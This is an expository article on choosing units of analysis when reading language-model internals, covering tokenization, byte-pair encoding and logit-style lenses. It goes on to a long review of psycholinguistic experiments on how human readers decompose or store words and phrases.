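# Tokens, Words or Concepts: Choosing Units of Analysis for Reading Language Models

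## Which units could a reading method use?

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, represents from the numbers inside it. With many of their methods, a researcher picks a point in the model's computation and gets back a ranked list of terms that describe it. These terms come from a set of possible entries, and someone has to decide what counts as one entry. It could be a fragment of a word, a whole word, a phrase, or something with no ordinary name.

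A poor choice of unit can garble a good result. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026) gave a Claude model a question whose answer depended on an unspoken intermediate step, photosynthesis. The closest their main readout came to naming it was the fragment "phot". When another prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the same readout showed "spider" in full. Replacing the internal direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, so the readout had found something the model uses. Both concepts were intermediate steps toward an answer, but only "spider" is a single token in the model's vocabulary.

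### How a tokenizer cuts up text

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into pieces called tokens before the model receives it. The tokens come from a fixed list that the developers draw up before training. They are a compromise between whole words and single characters. A list of whole words would never be complete, because names, misspellings and new words keep turning up. Single characters would cover everything, but an English word averages about five of them, according to University of Washington teaching material, so the model would have to process a far longer sequence.

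OpenAI's GPT models, among many others, get their list of tokens from byte-pair encoding. This began as a data compression method, and Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to split words in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. The procedure starts with single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. This version ignores pairs that cross a word boundary. The developers choose only the number of merges, and the finished list contains the original characters plus one new symbol per merge.

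Sennrich and colleagues give a toy text to try this on, in which "low" appears five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. If "_" marks the end of a word and ties go to the pair that comes first, ten merges proceed as follows.

| Merge | Pair | Count | New symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + _ | 9 | est_ |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
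| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |
| 6 | n + e | 6 | ne |
| 7 | ne + w | 6 | new |
| 8 | new + est_ | 6 | newest_ |
| 9 | low + _ | 5 | low_ |
| 10 | w + i | 3 | wi |

The word "lowest" does not occur in the toy text, but the tokenizer can still represent it as "low" plus "est_". A linguist would cut it in the same place, between two morphemes, the smallest parts of a word that carry meaning or grammatical function. "Newest" has the same structure but stays in one piece because it is common. The good cut in "lowest" was partly luck. If "widest" had occurred once instead of three times, "w" and "e" would have been the most frequent pair, by eight to seven, and would have been merged first. The resulting symbol "we" would straddle the morpheme boundary in both "low-er" and "new-est".

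The tokens in real vocabularies often don't match morphemes. Nair and Resnik (2023), in *Words, Subwords, and Morphemes*, point out that GPT-2's tokenizer splits "decomposition" into "dec", "om" and "position", although its morphemes are roughly "de", "compose" and "ition". OpenAI's documentation gives "encoding" as an example of a word that splits sensibly, into "encod" and "ing", but Haslett and Cai (2025), in *How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?*, found that three generations of the company's tokenizers split "encodings" into "enc" and "odings". Failing to split a word that has several morphemes is at least as common an error. For example, "telecommunications" is a single GPT-4 token. In the English reading materials that Nair and Resnik examined, GPT-2's tokenizer split only 5% of the words, while a program built to find morphemes split about 25%.

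A larger vocabulary does not necessarily stop a tokenizer from splitting words in the wrong places, because the right pieces may already be in it. In *Greed is All You Need*, Uzan, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) trained a byte-pair vocabulary that contained both "Ultra" and "modern", but the standard procedure still cut "Ultramodern" into "Ul", "tr", "am", "od" and "ern". An early merge had joined "a" and "m" across the boundary, which prevented either part from forming. They also compared cutting rules on a fixed vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens. On a score where 1 means full agreement with linguists' segmentations, the standard merges reached 0.63, while taking the longest available piece from the left each time reached 0.86.

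Tokens do carry some meaning, however. Haslett and Cai compared pairs of words in 41 languages and found that words with a token in common are closer in meaning than both random pairs and pairs that share a random chunk of the same length. But this is a tendency across many thousands of words, so it gives little help in interpreting any single token. For example, the GPT tokenizers split "lapin", the French word for rabbit, into "lap" and "in", and a reader who saw "lap" in a readout would think of the English word.

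### From activations to a list of tokens

The model turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest version of GPT-2). The vector at each position passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update, partly from the vectors at earlier positions, and adds it to the vector. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. In the first layer it encodes little beyond the token's identity, but by the last layer it holds the model's prediction of the next token.

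The unembedding matrix, W_U, turns that last vector into a forecast that people can read. The matrix has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by the vector compares the vector with each row in turn and gives each token a score, its logit. A function named softmax then converts the scores z into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose a model has only three tokens and uses vectors of two numbers, with the rows (2, 0) for "phot", (1, 1) for "leaf" and (0, −1) for "car". An activation of (2, 1) gives the scores 4, 3 and −1, which convert to probabilities of about 73%, 27% and less than 1%.

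The logit lens, which dates from 2020, is the simplest readout of all. It applies this final step to an activation h_ℓ from some earlier layer ℓ, as though the remaining layers did not exist:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

Here "norm" is the rescaling that the model itself applies before the unembedding. The method can work because each layer adds to a running total instead of replacing it, so a direction that stands for "leaf" at the end often stands for something similar a few layers earlier. But *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gives no plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT Neo. It also reports that the same content can take a different form from layer to layer, which it calls representational drift.

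Later lenses correct for the drift by adding a translation step before the unembedding. One of these is the J-lens, which produced the "phot" example. It scores each token by how much an activation disposes the model, on average over contexts, to output that token now or later. This improves readings in the earlier layers, but the lens still cannot score "photosynthesis". The scores come from W_U, which has one row per token, so a word without its own row cannot get a score however strongly the model represents it. In the three-token model above, the best possible result for "photosynthesis" is a high score for "phot".

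### The candidate units

Tokens are the default because they come free with the model. Researchers have tried or proposed several other units.

| Unit | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Token | One of the fixed text pieces that a model takes in and puts out | "phot" |
| Morpheme | The smallest part of a word that carries meaning or grammatical function | "clean" and "-er" in "cleaner" |
| Word | In English practice, a string of letters between spaces | "photosynthesis" |
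| Fixed phrase | Several words that work as one expression | "black hole" |
| Concept | What a word or phrase stands for, whatever the wording or language | the process by which plants turn light into sugar |
| Learned feature | A direction in activation space that a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild activations from a few directions at a time, has found | a direction active on text about plant biology |

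Linguists do not agree on what a word is. Nair and Resnik cite arguments that no scientific definition of the term holds across all human languages. The working definition in the table fails for Chinese, which does not put spaces between words.

"Concept" causes more trouble in practice because writers on language models use it in at least two senses. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), a study of how models copy text, looks for concepts in words of several tokens, which ties the concept to a stretch of text. An example from Gurnee and colleagues fits the looser sense in the table. They asked a model in Chinese for the opposite of "small", and the middle layers showed the English "big" alongside the Chinese answer. When they swapped the English directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese character for "long". What they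 changed was not tied to one language's word, although they had to use English tokens to identify it.

Unlike the other units in the table, a learned feature has no name at first. The training procedure finds a direction, and a person or another model has to describe it afterwards.

### Four separate choices

People who discuss "the unit" of a reading method tend to conflate four decisions, and a method can get some of them right and others wrong.

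The first choice is how to divide the input into tokens. Developers make this choice before training, and anyone who studies the finished model has to work with the result. Haslett and Cai sampled words from 41 languages. About a third of the English words take more than one token, and in each of the other 40 languages, most words do.

A researcher also has to choose the position at which to read. A model processes "Michael Jordan" as two tokens, and the first doesn't show which Michael is meant. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* describes how the model combines the two names at "Jordan" and retrieves information about the basketball player there. Words that the tokenizer has split seem to work similarly. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that at the last token of 85% of the words it tested, the model wrote an update promoting the whole word's meaning. This is part of the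 evidence for implicit words, which a model represents as units although its tokenizer has no single token for them. A researcher who reads one position too early will miss the word. An unspoken step like photosynthesis is harder to locate because it has no last token in the text, so the researcher has to search for the position.

The method then compares the activation with a set of reference vectors. The logit lens uses the rows of W_U. Other methods use activations averaged over many contexts, or directions from a sparse autoencoder.

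Last, the method has to return a name. With the logit lens, each row of W_U belongs to a token, and that token serves as the label. With other methods, the same direction can get different names. Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability data, lists two machine-written labels for one learned feature from Google's Gemma-2-27B. One model described the feature as "photosynthesis and related biological terms", and another described it more broadly as scientific terminology to do with photosynthesis and plant biology.

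The first and last choices are easy to confuse because a token lens labels what it finds with tokens from the same vocabulary used to split the input. Properties of the tokenizer can then look like properties of the model. *Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta tokens*, which applies the J-lens to the Chinese model Qwen 3.6-27B, found that the tokens that hinted at what the model was doing were often Chinese. A Chinese character carries far more information than an English letter, so one token can name a richer idea. The thoughts a token lens can display therefore depend partly on how a language is written.

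*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* shows that a method can read the right position but use the wrong directions. The paper tested whether activations in Llama-2-7b, a model from Meta, support analogies by addition and subtraction. For example, taking the vector for Paris, subtracting France and adding Italy should give a vector whose nearest match is Rome. The researchers put each name after the words "She travelled to" and read the activation at the name's last token, the position supported by the evidence on split words. The raw activations gave the right answer only about half the time. After a transformation called the "concept lens", activations from the same positions did about as well as the model does when asked to complete the analogy. The raw activations already contained the information, but it was mixed with other material that dominated the comparison.

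The "phot" readout went wrong at a different point. On the same prompt, a second lens, whose list included whole words, ranked "photosynthesis" near the top, so the model did represent the step. The J-lens had no entry for "photosynthesis", so it had neither a direction to compare nor a name to return.

None of this proves that the model computes with whole words. A method that uses a list of 12,700 words will return words, just as one that uses a list of tokens will return tokens. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an introduction to the J-lens, lists three requirements for accepting that a model has an internal representation of a concept: a way to identify it, evidence that it affects the output, and evidence that the same representation serves in different contexts. A sensible-looking name meets only the first requirement, and the method's vocabulary alone can produce one. This leaves open which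 unit the model computes with, and which units a readout must offer before a person can see it.

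## Do people take words apart when they read?

Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, faced the problem of units long before language models existed. They want to know whether a reader recognises "cleaner" through its morphemes, "clean" and "-er" (decomposition), or retrieves it from memory as a single entry (whole-word storage). Readers can't tell which they do, because recognising a familiar word takes well under a second and feels immediate, so researchers have to infer the units from small differences in response time.

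The two accounts differ on how much reading one word should help with reading a related one. If memory stores morphemes, "magnetic", "magnetism" and "magnetize" share the entry "magnet", so reading any of them should make the others easier to read, much as reading a word makes that same word easier to read again. If memory stores whole words, the three have separate entries, and reading one may help with another, but only as much as their similar spelling and meaning can explain.

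### Deciding whether a string is a word

In the lexical decision task, participants see a string of letters on a screen and press one key if it is a word and another if it is not. Researchers record response times and errors. Skilled readers typically take about 600 milliseconds (ms). The time reflects how easily the reader matches the string to something in memory, but researchers can't tell from it which step was slow. Participants also don't have to work out what the string means.

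Taft and Forster (1975), in *Lexical storage and retrieval of prefixed words*, got much of their evidence from strings that are not words. Some were stems of prefixed words, like "juvenate" from "rejuvenate". Others were the remains of words that only seem to have a prefix, like "pertoire" from "repertoire". Participants took longer to reject "juvenate" than "pertoire". Taft and Forster inferred that memory has an entry for "juvenate" but not for "pertoire", and that readers who find the entry need extra time to establish that the stem can't stand alone.

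The delay persisted when the stem had the wrong prefix. Participants took longer to reject "dejuvenate" than "depertoire", which suggests that they removed "de-" and found the stem behind it. A related effect appeared with real words such as "vent", which is also a stem that needs a prefix, as in "invent" and "prevent". Participants took longer to accept such words when the prefixed use was more frequent, as though the more common entry interfered.

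Suffixes have a similar effect. People reject "shootment" more slowly than "shootmant", which has no real suffix. When adults, adolescents and children judged nonwords such as "earist" and "earilt", every group made more errors on those with a real suffix, but only the adults and the 16- to 17-year-olds were also slower to reject them.

Nonwords provide only limited evidence about how people read real words. They have no entry in the mental lexicon, so readers may take them apart only after failing to find them whole. A comparison of real affixed words with unaffixed words that had the same endings found no evidence that recognition required decomposition. Researchers needed a way to detect the parts of a familiar word while someone was reading it.

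### Primes too brief to notice

People recognise a word faster if a related word came just before it, an effect psychologists call priming. If participants can see both words, they may notice how the pairs are related and start to anticipate the second word, so many experiments hide the first.

The procedure in Milin and colleagues (2017), *Discrimination in lexical decision*, is typical of masked priming. A row of hash marks, the mask, stays on the screen for 450 ms. A word in lower-case letters, the prime, replaces it for 48 ms. A string of capital letters, the target, then appears in the same place, and the participant decides whether it is a word. Participants are usually not conscious of the prime. The change to capitals makes it less likely that the prime helps them recognize the target merely because the two look alike.

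Researchers measure priming by comparing responses to a target after a related prime and after an unrelated one. If participants accept CLEAN in 590 ms after "cleaner" and in 620 ms after an unrelated word, the priming effect is 30 ms. Researchers can then vary the primes to test what the two words must share for the effect to appear.

Rastle, Davis and New (2004), in *The broth in my brother's brothel*, used this method to separate the effects of letters, morphemes and meaning. They showed each prime for about 40 ms and compared three kinds of word pair, each against unrelated primes.

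| Example | Target's letters inside the prime? | Prime looks like stem + suffix? | Related in meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| cleaner – CLEAN | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| corner – CORN | Yes | Yes | No |
| brothel – BROTH | Yes | No | No |

Pairs like "corner" and CORN produced as much priming as pairs like "cleaner" and CLEAN, and both produced significantly more than pairs like "brothel" and BROTH. Longtin, Segui and Hallé had reported similar findings for French a year earlier. According to Lupker (2023), later studies most often find the same pattern, with slightly more priming for the truly related pairs and often no significant priming for the "brothel" type.

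The effects are small. *Masked Morphological Priming and Sensitivity to the Statistical Structure of Form–to–Meaning Mapping* (2022) reports estimates for Italian readers of about 37 ms for related pairs, 14 ms for the "corner" type and 1 ms for pairs that shared only letters, compared with an average response time of 594 ms.

"Corner" became the central example because neither shared letters nor shared meaning explains why it primes "corn". "Brothel" contains all of "broth" but primes it much less, and a corner has nothing to do with corn. The two words differ in that "-er" is an English suffix and "-el" is not, so readers seem to have split "corner" into "corn" and "-er" because it looks like a word with that structure. They would have had no reason to do this if they had already consulted its meaning. Rastle and Davis therefore concluded that an early stage of reading splits words by their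 written form alone. This gives the right parts for "teacher" and "darkness", but the reader has to correct the split for "corner".

The result changes when people can see the prime. Amenta and Crepaldi (2012), in *Morphological Processing as We Know It*, reviewed experiments in which participants saw the prime for at least 70 ms or heard it. In these experiments, priming occurs only, or far more strongly, between words with related meanings. *Early decomposition in visual word recognition* notes that "agreement" then helps people recognize "agree", but "apartment" does not help with "apart". Wheeldon and colleagues describe the usual two-stage explanation, in which an early process splits words without regard to their actual structure, and a later one draws on what the reader has stored about their morphemes and meaning. The priming from a hidden "corner" would then come from the first stage,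 and the lack of priming from a visible "apartment" would come from the second.

The prime leaves the screen after 40 ms, but participants respond more than half a second later, and their brains can go on processing the prime in between. The experiments therefore don't show that splitting a word takes 40 ms. The short exposure makes deliberate strategies unlikely, but the prime's meaning could still affect the response.

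### The dispute over "corner"

Feldman, O'Connor and Moscoso del Prado Martín reported in 2009 that masked pairs such as "talker" and TALK produced more priming than pairs such as "corner" and CORN, which showed no reliable priming. If meaning affects priming even when readers are unaware of the prime, then either the early split takes meaning into account or meaning has a separate effect that begins just as early.

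In *Form and meaning in early morphological processing*, Davis and Rastle (2010) replied that these data did not contradict the existing evidence for splitting by form. They also compared the result with earlier ones on funnel plots, which plot each study's effect size against its precision. Precise studies should cluster near the true value, and less precise ones should scatter more widely. The missing "corner" effect was out of line with the rest of the literature. Davis and Rastle thought the most likely cause was the spelling of the particular word pairs, rather than their meaning. In *Must analysis of meaning follow analysis of form?*, Feldman, Milin and colleagues (2015) then reported effects of meaning with primes that lasted 48 ms and even 34 ms, so a slightly longer exposure can't explain the disagreement.

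Much of this dispute depends on the choice of test words. In the usual design, the related primes and the "corner" primes have different targets. Researchers match CLEAN and CORN on length and frequency as well as they can, but the two may differ in ways they did not control. Milin and colleagues avoided the problem by giving each of 42 targets three primes. LIMB, for example, followed "limber", "limbo" or "gazebo". If readers strip anything that looks like a suffix, "limber" should help more than "limbo", because "-er" is a suffix and "-o" is not. The researchers tested 170 students and found no difference. They had expected this result from discriminative learning models, which connect groups of letters directly to meanings. These models reproduce a range of supposedly morphological effects without storing any morphemes.

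This challenge is serious but not decisive. Even with "limber" and "limbo" primes combined, the advantage over unrelated primes fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), and an experiment that finds so little priming is poorly suited to detecting a difference between two kinds of it. More troubling for earlier work, the effect varied a good deal from one prime to another, and priming became significant only when the researchers left that variation out of their statistical model. Some published effects may therefore reflect the particular words used more than the category those words were supposed to represent.

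Another study that kept the target constant also supports a role for meaning. *Morphological processing is gradient not discrete in L1 and L2* (2022) compared five primes beginning with "bull". Native English readers showed priming from "bull", "bulls" and "bullish", but not from "bully", which has a suffix-like ending, or from "bullet". The conditions differed even in the fastest part of the analysis, where an early stage unaffected by meaning should have been easiest to see.

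Pooled results suggest that each side is partly right. Gu, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *What is the Origin of Rapid Morphological Effects?*, combined 44 masked priming studies, which included 2,225 native readers. For native readers, related pairs produced the most priming, the "corner" type less, and pairs that shared only letters the least. The Italian results had the same order, with a significant difference between the first two. So both a suffix-like ending and meaning seem to contribute to priming. If the true difference between "cleaner" and "corner" is small, many studies will miss it, which would explain why individual experiments disagree. A study that finds no difference therefore does not show that the effects are equal.

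A smaller meta-analysis found less clear evidence of priming for pairs of the "corner" type. In *Is There an Early Morphological Decomposition during L2 Lexical Access?*, Fernandes, Luna and colleagues (2023) expressed priming as a standardised effect size, which divides the difference in response times by their spread. Native readers' estimates were 0.257 for related pairs, 0.119 for the "corner" type and 0.015 for pairs that shared only letters. The "corner" estimate came from just four comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.017 to 0.255, and was not reliably different from either of the others. Fernandes and colleagues concluded that their data could fit either decomposition or an account based on statistical regularities without morphemes.

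Differences between readers may explain some of the disagreement. Fernandes and colleagues describe an experiment by Andrews and Lo (2013), who divided Australian readers into those relatively strong in spelling and those relatively strong in vocabulary. Truly related primes helped both groups about equally, but "corner" primes helped the spelling group more. So two laboratories could run the same experiment on different groups of students and reach different conclusions about whether meaning matters.

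People reading in a second language depend more on letters than native readers do. In the "bull" study, "bullet" helped them too, and Fernandes and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.106 for pairs that shared only letters, compared with almost none in native readers. In their meta-analyses, Gu and colleagues found that a true morphological relation gives second-language readers extra help beyond shared letters, while Fernandes and colleagues found no reliable difference. Either way, shared letters and shared morphemes are separable influences on reading, and their balance changes with a reader's experience.

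Recordings of electrical activity at the scalp could in principle time these steps more directly. *Neural mechanism underlying preview effects and masked priming effects* describes two responses, the N250 and the N400, that weaken when a masked prime and its target are the same word. The N250 occurs about 250 milliseconds after a word appears and seems to be sensitive to spelling. The N400 occurs at about 400 milliseconds, and researchers generally associate it with meaning. This gives a rough order of events, but it can't show when decomposition happens, because a repeated word has the same letters, morphemes and meaning as its prime. Brain-imaging studies of morphology haven't settled the argument either, since some of them support an early influence of meaning.

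### A root that is not a continuous string

In English, a shared morpheme is hard to separate from a shared run of letters, because a stem usually stays in one piece. Hebrew is a better test. Most Hebrew words combine a root, typically three consonants, with a pattern that supplies vowels and sometimes further consonants. The root k-t-v, which has to do with writing, appears in "kotev" (writes) and "hikhtiv" (dictated). Hebrew spelling omits many vowels, but letters that mark a vowel can still interrupt the root. The two words are spelled roughly KOTV and HKTIV, so a reader who recognises the same root in both has to pick out three letters that are not always next to each other.

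Frost, Forster and Deutsch (1997) tested whether Hebrew readers take words apart. Using masked primes, they found that a root sped up recognition of words derived from it. Words with related meanings but different roots did not prime each other, so similar meaning could not explain the effect. Sharing a word pattern produced no priming. They took this as evidence that the root is a unit in readers' memory but that the pattern, at least in the words they tested, is not.

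Later evidence is clearer for roots than for patterns. Across 229 priming experiments with 4,710 speakers of Semitic languages, both roots and patterns produced priming in Arabic and Hebrew. The root effects could be distinguished from the effects of similar form and meaning, but similar form and grammatical function might still explain the pattern effects.

English shows a similar imbalance between stems and endings. Cho, Pires and Brennan (2024) ran a large experiment on the past-tense ending "-ed", with either 34 or 150 ms between the start of the prime and the start of the target. They could not distinguish the ending's effect from that of shared letters, but their accompanying meta-analysis found priming for roots and prefixes. "Morpheme" may be too broad a name for the unit readers use, because the evidence is good for the part that carries most of a word's meaning but weaker for some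 of the grammatical parts around it.

The Hebrew results are also a reason not to treat morphemes as a better kind of token. Byte-pair encoding can only merge neighbouring symbols. It could learn a token for the root from words where the three letters are adjacent, but that token would not match KOTV, where O separates K from T. Even a tokenizer that split every English word exactly as a linguist would could not represent the root that the two Hebrew words share.

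### From splitting to understanding

The experiments are good evidence that skilled readers respond to the internal structure of written words early and unintentionally. The evidence for a first stage that ignores meaning entirely is weaker. "Corner" probably produces more priming than "brothel", but truly related words probably produce still more, even when readers don't notice the prime.

Splitting words by form also fails to explain some of the relations that readers detect. Crepaldi and colleagues tested irregular verbs and found that a masked "fell" speeds recognition of "fall", although "fell" has no suffix to remove and does not contain "fall" as a stem. Readers must connect the two at a level where they count as forms of the same verb. A unit at that level would be more like a dictionary entry than a piece of spelling.

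People could split words this way without building their meanings from the parts. The clearest example is "corner", which comes from the experiments most often cited for decomposition. Readers can't work out its meaning from "corn" and "-er", so they must have it stored in memory under the whole word, even if they split the word early on.

The same could be true of words whose parts do make sense. "Cleaner" can mean a person with a job or a bottle of liquid, and you can't tell which from "clean" plus "-er". Readers may use the parts to find the word and then retrieve what they know about it as a whole. Priming experiments can't easily rule this out, because they show only that seeing "cleaner" helps people decide faster that CLEAN is a word. Other lexical decision experiments give more direct evidence that readers store whole words. Even among words whose stems are equally common, how often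 the exact form occurs affects how quickly people recognise it.

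## When do people store a word or phrase whole?

People recognise common words faster than rare ones, so response times are a clue to which units people store in memory. Two frequencies might matter for a word like "walked". Its surface frequency is how often the exact form "walked" occurs. Its base frequency is how often the stem occurs in any form, including "walk", "walks" and "walking". Response times should follow base frequency if readers recognise "walked" through its stem, and surface frequency if they have stored the form itself.

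Taft made both comparisons in 1979. According to Sereno and Jongman (1997), Taft found that base frequency and surface frequency each affected response times when the other was equal. Burani, Salmaso and Caramazza later found the same in Italian.

A surface frequency effect shows that experience with the whole form matters, but a separate entry for that form is only one possible explanation. Response times cover the whole process of recognition. Readers who always split "walked" into "walk" and "-ed" still have to put the parts back together, and they may do this faster for combinations they have met often. Taft defended an account of this kind in 2004.

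### Full listing and the dual-route race

The simplest theory of storage is full listing (Butterworth, 1983), in which every word form a person knows has its own entry, including regular forms like "walked". People can still know the rules under this theory. Bien (2011) points out that Butterworth allowed listed forms to mark the boundaries between their morphemes, and saw no reason why a form that a rule can produce should be available only through the rule. Full listing easily explains surface frequency effects, but it needs something more, such as links between related entries, to explain base frequency effects.

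Schreuder and Baayen (1995) proposed that readers use two routes at once. A direct route looks up the whole word, while a decomposing route finds the stem and the ending and combines them. The reader responds when the first route finishes.

A race between the two routes, using invented numbers, shows what this predicts. Suppose it takes 700 − 50 × log₁₀(f) milliseconds (ms) to retrieve an entry that occurs f times per million words, and the decomposing route takes another 50 ms to split and recombine the word. For a stem with a base frequency of 100, decomposing always takes 600 + 50 = 650 ms. The direct route's time depends on the surface frequency of the form.

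| Surface frequency (per million) | Direct route | Decomposing route | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 ms | 650 ms | 650 ms |
| 2 | 685 ms | 650 ms | 650 ms |
| 20 | 635 ms | 650 ms | 635 ms |
| 40 | 620 ms | 650 ms | 620 ms |

Raising a form's surface frequency from 1 to 2 per million makes no difference, because the decomposing route wins either way. Raising it from 20 to 40 saves 15 ms. So the race predicts a surface frequency effect for common forms but not for rare ones, and with these numbers the threshold is 10 per million. If the stem were ten times as common, decomposing would take 600 ms, and the direct route would win only above 100 per million.

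Response times vary from one occasion to the next, so the boundary is not sharp. Suppose decomposing always took 650 ms, while the direct route took either 600 or 700 ms with equal probability. Each route alone would average 650 ms, but the faster of the two on each occasion would average 625 ms. The direct route can therefore speed up responses even when it is usually slower.

### Dutch plurals

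Some nouns, such as "bride", occur mostly in the singular, and others, such as "pea", mostly in the plural (Reifegerste, Meyer and Zwitserlood, 2017, *Inflectional complexity and experience affect plural processing in younger and older readers*). According to *Grammatical and Notional Number*, several studies have found that people recognise the singular faster than the plural only for nouns like "bride". They recognise "pea" and "peas" about equally fast. If readers always reached plurals through the stem, "peas" should also take longer than "pea".

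In *Singulars and Plurals in Dutch*, Baayen, Dijkstra and Schreuder (1997) studied regular Dutch plurals in "-en" and concluded that readers store the frequent ones whole. Their mathematical model of the race between retrieving a word whole and decomposing it reproduced the response times with essentially one adjustable number, the speed of the decomposing route. That route was slow, which they attributed to "-en" being mainly a verb ending in Dutch, so that a reader who splits a noun plural has to resolve a conflict about what the ending means. Their third experiment supports this explanation, because surface frequency had a solid effect on nouns in "-en" but none on verbs, for which the usual reading of the ending is correct.

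A single mechanism can also explain the Dutch results. Davis, van Casteren and Marslen-Wilson (2003), in *Frequency effects in processing inflected Dutch nouns*, trained a neural network to go from spelling to meaning without separate routes. It produced the same pattern, but only when the training words included verbs in "-en" as well as nouns. Both accounts therefore depend on the ambiguity of the ending, so the experiments are better evidence that ambiguity matters than that readers use two competing routes.

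### A threshold in English

In *Frequency Effects and the Representational Status of Regular Inflections*, Alegre and Gordon (1999) looked for the point at which surface frequency starts to matter. In five lexical decision experiments, they kept base frequency nearly constant within each set of inflected words and varied surface frequency. They also tested single-morpheme adjectives such as "nimble", which readers have to store whole because they have no smaller parts. The slopes below come from four of the experiments.

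| Words | Base frequency (per million) | Surface frequency (per million) | Change in response time for a roughly tenfold rise in surface frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflected | 49–60 | 0–44 | −32 ms |
| Inflected, commoner part of the same set | 49–60 | Above 6 | −44 ms |
| Inflected | 49–60 | 0–6 | +6 ms (not reliable) |
| Adjectives | Does not apply | 0–6 | −57 ms |
| Inflected | 25–31 | 0–24 | −23 ms (reliable across participants but not across words) |
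| Adjectives | Does not apply | 0–24 | −92 ms |

Surface frequency had no detectable effect on inflected words that occurred up to about 6 times per million, but it did affect more common ones. The adjectives are an important control because counts this low are unreliable. A few more occurrences in the sample would change them a lot, and that alone could hide an effect, but the counts still predicted responses to equally rare adjectives.

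People also responded faster to words with a higher base frequency. Among inflected words with surface frequencies up to 24, average response times were 563 ms for stems with a frequency of about 100, 603 ms for about 50 and 626 ms for about 25. These averages come from different experiments with different participants, so comparing them is less reliable than comparing results within one experiment.

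The figure of 6 per million comes from splitting one experiment's words at the median, so it shouldn't be taken as a constant of human memory. The invented race also suggests that the boundary should move with the stem, because rarer stems slow the decomposing route and so should give surface frequency more influence. Alegre and Gordon tested a similar prediction and found no reliable trend. The slopes were −11 ms for the most common stems, −31 ms for the middle group and −21 ms for the rarest. They had not designed the experiments for this test, but the result doesn't support a simple competition between surface and base frequency.

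### When a word is commoner than its base

Most complex words are rarer than the word they contain, as "infirm" is rarer than "firm". "Insane" is an exception, occurring 191,250 times in one large text collection, against 84,260 for "sane". Hay (2001) argued in *Lexical frequency in morphology* that the ratio between the two frequencies determines how easily people take a word apart, whatever its absolute frequency. This is because, in the dual-route race, a common whole form speeds up the direct route and a common base speeds up the decomposing route, so which route is faster depends on their relative frequency.

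In Hay's experiment, people judged which words were more "complex", meaning easier to break down into smaller meaningful units. They rated words with more common bases as more complex. Hay also found that common words were no more likely than rare ones to have drifted from the meanings of their parts. Even a very common word can be easy to analyse if its base is more common still, while a rare word can be opaque if its parts are rarer.

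Later results have been mixed. Monakhov (2024), in *Parsability revisited and reassessed*, reviews contrary findings on pronunciation, meaning and the order of suffixes. In a Spanish experiment modelled on Hay's, native speakers did not rate words as more complex when their bases were more common. Another problem is that the ratio tends to classify common words as wholes and rare words as combinations, because the more common a word is, the more likely it is to be more common than its base.

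Some of Monakhov's Russian examples don't fit the rule. The verb "za-hmeletj" (get tipsy) is about four times as common as its base, but Monakhov considers it easy to analyse because many verbs share its pattern of the prefix "za-" followed by an open slot. If that is right, memory may hold patterns with a gap in them as well as words and morphemes. Hay's measure also doesn't closely match everyday reading, because people have time to think about a word when they rate its complexity, but not when they recognise it in half a second.

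### What shifts the balance

Bertram, Schreuder and Baayen (2000) examined three other influences on whether readers store a word or compute it: the type of word formation, whether the affix has a second function (as the Dutch "-en" does), and productivity (how freely people use the affix to make new words).

English speakers readily form new words with the suffix "-ness" but hardly ever with "-th", as in "warmth". One measure of this productivity takes the number of words with a suffix that occur exactly once in a text collection and divides it by the total number of occurrences of all words with that suffix. The result estimates the chance that the next word with the suffix will be new. *An Amorphous Model for Morphological Processing in Visual Comprehension* (Baayen, Milin and colleagues, 2011) gives values of 0.0047 for "-ness" and 0.0001 for "-th". On the traditional view, a productive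 suffix appears in many rare words that readers have had little chance to store whole, so readers must break them into parts. An unproductive suffix survives mainly in a few familiar words, which readers can retrieve whole.

People are also more likely to store a word whole when its meaning doesn't follow from its parts. "Business" means a company or trade rather than the state of being busy, so people need to store its meaning, as they do for "corner", even if they split its written form when reading.

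Storing every form of a word whole takes more memory in languages with many endings. Serbian nouns have six cases in the singular and plural, so the 270 nouns that Baayen and colleagues used to train one model had 3,240 combinations of noun, case and number. In Turkish, each ending usually adds to the meaning in a regular way, which makes words easier to process from their parts. People may still store words whole in a language with many endings. Bertram, Laine and colleagues found evidence of this for regular nouns in Finnish, which also has extensive case inflection.

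Frequency effects also depend on the task. Baayen and colleagues ran two experiments with the same Serbian nouns. Base frequency predicted how quickly people read the words in sentences, but surface frequency was slightly better at predicting lexical decisions about the words in isolation. They explain that a sentence helps readers anticipate a word and its case, while readers without a sentence rely on how common the form is in general. The same memory can therefore produce different frequency effects, and a lexical decision experiment may overstate how much readers rely on whole forms in ordinary text.

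### Phrases made of ordinary parts

Participants in Arnon and Snider (2010) decided whether four-word strings such as "don't have to worry" were possible English phrases. They responded faster to common phrases than to rarer ones, and the frequencies of the individual words and shorter sequences did not explain the difference. This effect is more surprising for "don't have to worry" than for an idiom such as "pull strings", which people have to store whole because they can't work out its meaning from its words.

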